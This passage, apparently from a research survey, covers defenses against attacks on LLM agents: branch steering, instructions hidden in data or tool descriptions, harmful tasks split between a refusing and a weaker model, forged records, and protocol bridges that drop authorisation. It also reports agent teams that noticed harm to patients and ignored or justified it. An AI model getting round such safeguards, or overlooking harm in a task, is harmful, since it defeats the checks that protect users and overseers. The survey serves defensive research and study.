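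In *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*, Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026) found that branch steering succeeded in 87.8% of 74 attack set-ups against a CaMeL-style agent, almost as high as the 90.5% against an ordinary agent. Their remedy, COBRA, fixes in advance which destinations and other parameters each branch may use. No attack succeeded against COBRA, and the agent kept 97% of its performance on ordinary tasks. The fixed list of payees suggested earlier would protect the invoice service in the same way.

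### What people have to get right

Every design that relies on labels needs someone to decide which data to trust and which actions to restrict. If the company labels its shared folder as trusted and suppliers can upload files to it, the software will treat the suppliers' files as trusted, even if it enforces the policy without error. In their tests, Costa and colleagues labelled a type of data as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. That gives a clear baseline, but a company can't do the same because it doesn't have a list of future attacks.

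*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports that FIDES and CaMeL also assume that the user, the planning model and the tools are trustworthy. An attacker who can edit a tool's description can therefore insert text that the planner reads directly.

Costa and colleagues' model also omits side channels such as message timing and network packet size, which may reveal information to someone who can't read the agent's messages.

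### The cost in completed tasks

Researchers usually test these designs on AgentDojo, which has 97 tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and chat software. The attacks are hidden in the data that the agent reads. In 2025, using GPT-4o, Costa and colleagues counted 152 genuine successes for the attacker against an ordinary agent and none against FIDES. Without its rules, FIDES let 21 attacks through, because the planner could open an untrusted variable and carry on as normal. However, the rules also reduced the number of tasks FIDES could complete. When there was no attack, it completed 52.5% of the banking tasks, compared with 98.8% for the ordinary agent.

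Kolluri and colleagues argue that this comparison is unfair to FIDES. Companies often require a person to approve every consequential action by an ordinary agent, whereas FIDES needs approval only when an action would break a rule. They therefore counted the tasks each agent could finish without approval. They also built Prudentia, a version of FIDES whose planner is given the rules and can take them into account when planning.

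| Agent | AgentDojo tasks | Model | Completed without human approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, approval for every consequential action | All | o3-mini | 24.3% |
| FIDES | All | o3-mini | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | All | o3-mini | 59.1% |
| CaMeL with rules | Banking | GPT-5.2 | 37.5% |
| Randori | Banking | GPT-5.2 | 75.0% |

The last two rows come from Garby and colleagues. CaMeL completed 66.7% of the banking tasks with its rules switched off, and lost almost half of those successes with them on. Randori, which always enforces its rules, did at least as well as CaMeL did without rules. Endorsement explains part of Randori's result, since removing it lowered the score by about 10 to 13 percentage points in tests with two other models. All these figures are uncertain because there are only 16 different banking tasks.

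Prudentia can also ask a person to endorse data. If an email contains a list of ten jobs, a person can approve the email once instead of approving ten actions. This saves time, but that one decision has to be right for all ten actions.

Better models seem to lose less performance under these defenses. Peters-Gill and colleagues measured the loss on 112 industrial maintenance tasks, using several agents that each ran CaMeL without extra rules. Completion fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Most of the remaining failures occurred because the planner had to commit to a program before seeing the data. On tasks that involve operating a computer, where much more can change during the task, Foerster and colleagues' agent kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models.

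In a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, none of 949 attacks succeeded against GPT-5.5 without CaMeL, so a company might wonder whether CaMeL is still worth using. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding that the model is immune, because attackers who adapted their methods succeeded against every leading model tested in a large public competition.

### Checking each action against written rules

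A simpler safeguard checks only the proposed action and ignores where the proposal came from. Koomullil, whose composition theorem appeared earlier, also built such a check for an agent that manages files. Each tool has preconditions, such as the file being in a certain folder, belonging to the user or being older than a certain age. The software blocks any proposed action that fails a precondition.

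Koomullil planned to test the check by hiding instructions in the text the agent read, but the agent's model, GPT-5, almost always ignored them. Koomullil instead inserted 18 unsafe actions directly into the agent's list of proposals. This is a better test of the check, because a fault can show up even when the model would have ignored the hidden instructions.

| Safeguard | Unsafe actions blocked |
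|---|---|
| None | 0 of 18 |
| Deny-list of forbidden patterns | 5 of 18 (28%) |
| Checked preconditions | 12 of 18 (67%) |

The check blocked none of six legitimate deletions and similar actions. It fell well short of Koomullil's target of blocking 95% of the unsafe actions, but none of the six it missed broke a written rule. Five were deletions in a task that allowed up to five, and the check blocked the sixth attempt. The other missed action moved a recently changed file, and the rules set a minimum age for deleting files but not for moving them.

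Koomullil's Lean-checked proof guarantees that every action in an approved sequence met its preconditions. It can't guarantee that the preconditions cover everything the company considers unsafe. The misses were therefore faults in the specification, and a better proof would not have prevented them. Stopping the five deletions would require a rule about which files the agent may delete, not just how many.

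An action that an attacker caused can also satisfy a precondition. If a supplier's email leads the agent to pay a genuine invoice twice, each payment may go to an approved account for an approved amount. To block the second payment, the company would need labels showing that the email prompted it, or a rule that takes past payments into account.

### Guarantees that hold for any model output

Koomullil's check doesn't depend on the language model being robust, because its proof covers any action the model might propose. The guarantees of CaMeL and FIDES hold whatever the quarantined model returns, but they require the planner to receive only trusted text, or the software to restrict the planner's actions once it has read untrusted text. LLMbda's guarantee is stronger in this respect, because if a plan contains no endorsements, even a fully compromised planner can't bypass the checks built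 into the tools.

RobustRAG's guarantee allows the model to fail completely on a corrupted passage, but it requires enough correct answers from the genuine passages. Its keyword certificate also depends on how one particular model answers from each set of keywords, so changing or compressing the model means repeating the calculation.

Proofs that hold for any model output are easier to combine because they need no assumption about what the previous stage produces. Unlike a classifier's certificate, a check on payments has no margin to exceed, so it still blocks any payment to an account that isn't on the list, even if quantisation changes the agent's model or someone has planted a backdoor in it. Checks also combine with each other, because if the software carries out an action only when two checks accept it, the action satisfies both sets of rules.

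An attacker can still cause refusals, as with the uncertified invoices in the previous section. If every refusal prompts a request for human approval, people may start approving requests without checking them, which Kolluri and colleagues call confirmation fatigue.

Designs that track the origin of data also need every value to keep its label when it moves from one program to another. If the text of an email loses its label and ends up in a planner's instructions, the planner cannot trace it to the supplier who wrote it.

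## Can agents and controls that are safe apart be unsafe together?

The guarantees in the previous section each protect the actions of one agent. Suppose the invoice company divides the work between two agents. A records agent can add accounts to the list of approved payees but can't send money, and a payments agent can pay any account on the list but can't change it. Neither agent alone can send money to an account that a fraudster chose, so each passes a check for that result. Together they can if a supplier's email leads the records agent to add the fraudster's account.

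### Spera's theorem

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, turns this kind of example into a theorem. A capability is anything a system can do. A rule (S, T) states that whoever has all the capabilities in the set S also gains those in the set T. The closure of a set A is everything obtainable from A by applying the rules repeatedly:

C₀ = A, and Cᵢ₊₁ = Cᵢ together with T for every rule (S, T) whose S lies entirely within Cᵢ.

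The calculation stops when a round adds nothing new. A set of capabilities is safe if its closure contains nothing forbidden.

Let u₁ be the ability to add accounts to the list, u₂ the ability to pay accounts on the list, and f the forbidden ability to pay any account. The only rule is that u₁ and u₂ together give f.

| Starting capabilities | Does the rule apply? | Closure | Safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
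| u₁ | No, u₂ is missing | u₁ | Yes |
| u₂ | No, u₁ is missing | u₂ | Yes |
| u₁ and u₂ | Yes | u₁, u₂ and f | No |

Two safe sets can therefore have an unsafe union, as the theorem states. This can happen only if some rule has at least two preconditions. If every rule had only one, each new capability would trace back to a single starting capability, and an agent with that starting capability could reach the new one alone.

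Checking agents in pairs isn't enough either. Suppose a third agent reads suppliers' emails. Its access and u₁ together let a supplier get an account onto the list, and that ability plus u₂ gives f. No two of the agents can reach f, but the three together can.

### What the theorem rules out

Spera grants that the logic is old. Rules of this form have been standard in logic programming since the 1970s, and security researchers have spent decades studying how attackers combine privileges. *Capability Safety as Datalog*, a 2026 paper that builds on the theorem, connects the definitions to Datalog, an established logic language.

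Spera overstates the result by also concluding that better component design can't fix the problem. If the payments agent refused every newly added account until a person confirmed it, u₁ and u₂ would no longer give f. The theorem rules out relying on separate checks of what each agent can do, but still allows for verifying the agents together.

The joint check is easy because software only has to pool all the agents' capabilities and compute one closure, which takes time proportional to the size of the rule list. A company could also prepare a list of the smallest unsafe sets and check whether its agents' combined capabilities contain any of them. Software can quickly decide whether a given set belongs on this list by computing the set's closure, then computing it again with each capability removed in turn, although Spera claims that the problem is coNP-complete, which would mean that no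 known method is efficient in every case. The difficulty is that the list may be very long. If a forbidden result has ten requirements and there are two ways to meet each one, there are at least 1,024 smallest unsafe sets.

The joint check also depends on rules written in advance. If nobody has written down that being able to edit the list and pay the people on it means being able to pay anyone, the two agents pass the joint check too. Spera leaves learning the rules from records of agents' behaviour to future research.

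Rules with several preconditions seem to be common. Spera examined 900 records of tool use from two public benchmarks and found at least one such dependency in 42.6% of them (47.4% in one benchmark and 36.5% in the other). These were ordinary dependencies, such as needing both a flight and a hotel booking before issuing an itinerary, so the figure doesn't measure how often agents combine to do harm. Software inferred the dependencies in the benchmark with the higher rate. Two people who labelled a sample mostly agreed with each other, but a comparison with independent labels on two further benchmarks is pending.

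### Harmful tasks divided between models

The invoice company can check its own agents together, but there may be nobody who can do the same for models that belong to different firms. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) studies attackers who split a harmful task into parts. A capable model that refuses harmful requests does the parts that look harmless, and a weaker model that rarely refuses does the rest. In one test, a pair of models succeeded 43% of the time, although neither succeeded more than about 3% of the time alone.

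The capable model never produced a harmful answer, so testing it for harmful answers would have found nothing wrong. The weaker model passed such tests mainly because it lacked skill, which is a fragile kind of safety. The models are now old, and another language model judged whether each attempt had worked. But a later paper, *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025), also found that dividing tasks raised the rate of misuse, although the increase was smaller for cybersecurity questions than for biology questions.

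A weaker model can also cause trouble inside a single system, where companies often delegate work to cheaper models. *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (2026) measured how often a forged record led an agent to replace a correct answer with the attacker's wrong one. This happened in at most 2% of trials when the sub-agents were models of the same tier, but in 11% to 61% when they were weaker. The paper concludes that a system's safety depends on its weakest agent. A system can be even less safe than that agent, as in the payee example, where neither agent could cause the harm alone.

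### Protocols joined by a bridge

Agents from different suppliers need shared protocols to work together. The Model Context Protocol, for example, connects language models to tools, and the Agent-to-Agent protocol lets agents hand tasks to one another. A company that uses both may need a bridge, a program that passes messages between the two protocols.

Zheng and Zhang (*AgentRFC*, 2026) modelled five combinations of agent protocols and used software to check every state that a small version of each could reach. The combined systems failed 20 of 21 security requirements. In one pattern, an instruction hidden in a tool's output crosses the bridge between two protocols and leads an agent to delegate more authority than it received. In another, an operation that needs the user's consent under one protocol goes through a protocol that has no consent step. The bridge's actions may appear in neither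 protocol's log.

Zheng and Zhang conclude that security properties of single protocols can break when a bridge connects them, and that studying the protocols separately could not have revealed any of the 20 failures they found. The idea is sound, but the five protocols they studied were not secure alone, since checking each against 11 principles found 33 violations in 55 checks. Some of the 20 failures start from one of these violations, such as a protocol not limiting how far an agent may delegate. The separate models also unsurprisingly missed the failures, because a model of one protocol doesn't include the bridge.

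The results also depend on how Zheng and Zhang modelled the bridges, because no protocol specifies what a bridge must check. Their models had only two or three agents and two capabilities, which is enough to show that a failure is possible but not that a larger system is safe. The findings are preliminary, and they are withholding the full details until the affected developers have had time to respond.

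### Keeping authorisation intact

A bridge can also drop the labels that single-agent information-flow designs rely on. *CONTINUITY* (Zheng and Yang, 2026) examines the conditions required for authorisation and records of origin to survive several hand-offs.

Suppose a policy check approves a payment of £5,000 to "merchant 9". A second program looks up the merchant's account number, replaces it with a fraudster's, and signs the result. The signature is genuine, the payment tool is on the allowed list, and a final permit matches the altered payment. Every local check passes because none compares the account in the final payment with the merchant in the approved one.

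Their system, Continuity, rests on seven conditions:

1. The chain starts with a signed grant of authority from an issuer the company trusts.
2. Earlier stages guarantee everything that each later stage assumes.
3. Every security-related value stays the same, or a trusted source other than the program that changed it confirms the change. A company directory could confirm merchant 9's account number.
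4. No program increases its own authority. Untrusted data, such as the total on an invoice, can enter a protected field only with a signed release for that exact value.
5. The permit covers exactly the action that the final program carries out.
6. Just before acting, the final program checks that the permit is current, unused and not revoked.
7. Every route to a protected action passes through such a final check.

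Zheng and Yang prove that if all seven hold and nobody can forge a signature, every protected action has a valid record linking it to the original grant. This is true even if an attacker completely controls the language model. The proof applies the assume-guarantee rule one hand-off at a time. The authority is valid at the start, each accepted step keeps it valid, and the last check ties it to the action.

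The tests covered 32 kinds of fault in four settings, with 20 variations of each, for a total of 2,560 attacks. None of the attacks caused a harmful action under Continuity, while 65.6% did under the best of six incomplete set-ups. Continuity also completed all 700 legitimate tasks and referred all 200 ambiguous ones for review. It typically took about 7 milliseconds to process an action, not counting the language model or the network.

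These conformance tests check whether software enforces its stated rules. They don't estimate how often real attacks would succeed. Zheng and Yang, who founded the security company ZAST.AI, designed the faults around the conditions and ran no language model. The 65.6% means the incomplete set-up failed on 84 of the 128 combinations of fault and setting, so choosing different faults would have changed the figure. The tests that removed one protection at a time are more informative. Leaving a single route around the final check caused failures on 24 of the 128 combinations, even though every check on the normal route still worked.

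Continuity doesn't establish whether its trusted sources are right. If the records agent maintains the company directory and a supplier's email causes it to change merchant 9's account number to a fraudster's, the directory will confirm that number and all seven conditions can still hold. To prevent this, the company would have to treat changes to the directory as protected actions too.

### A proof for every action

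*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) requires more than valid authorisation. The parties write a formal contract, such as "spend no more than £10,000 this month", and the agent must prove that each tool call keeps to it. A program called the Airlock works out what the agent has to prove, checks the proof, and runs the call only if the proof is correct.

The statement to prove depends on a model of the tool, which lists every state the system might pass through during the call. Let s be the state before the call and s′ a state the model allows during it. For every s that satisfies the contract and matches what the agent can see, the agent must prove that

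at least one s′ exists, and every such s′ satisfies the contract.

Suppose the company has spent £7,000 and the bank may add a fee of up to £150. The agent can prove that a payment of £2,800 is safe, because the total would be at most £9,950, but it can't prove that £2,900 is safe, because the total could reach £10,050. Finding a proof may be hard, but the agent has to do that, and checking a proof is much easier. Unlike the written preconditions in the previous section, this approach doesn't require anyone to work out in advance which payments are safe.

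Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the agreed protection holds at every moment from the start of the contract until it closes, however the agent behaves. The theorem assumes that:

- the proof checker never accepts a false proof;
- the Airlock runs as specified, and its own control program keeps to the contract between the agent's calls;
- the tool models cover everything that can happen during a call, including changes made by others;
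- the Airlock's records correctly describe the outside world;
- the contract's conditions are enough to ensure the protection the parties want;
- the agent can act only through the Airlock.

None of these assumptions concerns the agent's honesty, so the company can replace the language model without repeating the analysis of the tools.

The framework also lets designers combine modules, such as one for payments and one for bookings, without proving everything again, as long as running one module changes the other only in ways the other's proof already allows. If the payments module's proof assumes that only staff edit the payee list, a module that lets an agent edit the list would violate this condition. The designers would then have to analyse the two modules together, which is how the framework could expose the problem that Spera's theorem describes.

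So far the theory covers one agent under one contract. It treats a second agent with its own contract as part of the outside world, and the tool models must allow for whatever that agent might do. If they allow for too many possibilities, the first agent can't prove that any useful action is safe.

### Contracts that hold with some probability

When nobody can write an exact model, a contract might hold only most of the time. In the May 2026 position paper *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues argue that agents need three successive checks because the necessary information becomes available at different times. For a robot in a care home, the first check tests whether its plan follows the caregiver's instructions and the rules before it moves. Once the robot has observed its surroundings, the second tests whether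 it is certified to work in them. The third monitors its movements for collisions and excessive force. The guarantee from each check is the assumption for the next.

If the guarantees hold with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, then by the Fréchet bound described earlier, all three hold with probability at least p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2. Bensalem and colleagues also give an exact formula, which multiplies p₁ by the probability that the second guarantee holds given the first, and by the probability that the third holds given the first two.

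They propose another lower bound that adds the probability of joint failure for every pair of checks, but it is wrong as stated. Suppose all three checks use the same language model and fail on the same 10% of tasks. The basic bound is 70%, and their formula adds 10% for each of the three pairs, giving 100%, although the system fails on 10% of tasks. Adding only two of the three pairs gives 90%, which is correct here, and a bound built this way is always valid. The error matters because copies of one model often fail together.

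Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet has a good way to estimate these probabilities for language-model agents, whose steps depend on one another. The probabilities would need remeasuring whenever the model changed, and they may also drift as the agent's surroundings change. Like other measured success rates, they don't cover an attacker who chooses the tasks. The framework covers only one agent. For several agents, Bensalem and colleagues suggest also checking that each message between agents traces back to a person with the authority to give the instruction, which is close to what Continuity does.

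| Approach | What it guarantees | What it assumes | Covers several agents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spera's joint check | The agents' combined capabilities can't produce a forbidden result | A complete list of rules and capabilities | Yes |
| Continuity | Every protected action has a valid chain of authorisation | Trusted sources are right, and no route avoids the final check | Yes, along a chain of hand-offs |
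| Proof-carrying contracts | The agreed protection holds throughout | Accurate tool models, an isolated agent and suitable conditions | Not yet |
| Probabilistic contracts | A minimum probability that all the checks' guarantees hold | Probability estimates that still apply | Not yet |

### Teams with no attacker

A team of agents can be less safe than a single agent even when every member is trying to do its job and nobody is attacking. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, gave the same programming task to single agents and to teams of a manager and eight programmers. Every team member used the same Claude model as the single agent.

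The agents were asked to build software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but it couldn't do both. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Meeting the 95% goal meant catching at least 27 of them, which would cost at least $1,445 per patient on average. The agents therefore had to decide how much safety to give up to reduce the cost.

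With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' software than for the single agents' software. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and five or less for the remaining two. In a second task, building a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points. A company therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of a single agent, or even from tests of the same team on another task.

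Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility. Each programmer worked on one part of the software, and teams were less likely to test the whole program on real data. When an agent noticed that the program was missing sepsis cases, it was more likely to ignore the problem, justify it or leave it to someone else.

To test this explanation, they recorded whether any agent in a run had tested the whole program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it. Across all five models, single agents scored 24.1 points higher than teams on the sepsis task. After accounting for those three behaviours, the difference fell to 3.9 points and was no longer statistically significant. This is good evidence but not conclusive, because the language model that labelled the behaviours had access to each run's outcome. It had to support each label with a quotation, but the outcome could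 still have influenced its labels. On the news task, the behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

Having agents review one another's work didn't reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down the whole system's safety requirements before dividing the work, and to make one programmer the safety lead, with authority to change any file. This brought the teams close to the single agents' level in almost every case. A similar arrangement worked for teams writing consulting proposals, although for most models the gap between teams and single agents on that task was small to begin with. All the tests used Claude models, so other companies' models may behave differently.

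In the invoice service, a safety lead with the same powers could correct both the payee list and the payments. That might make an honest team more careful, but a fraudster who misled the safety lead by email would no longer need a second agent.
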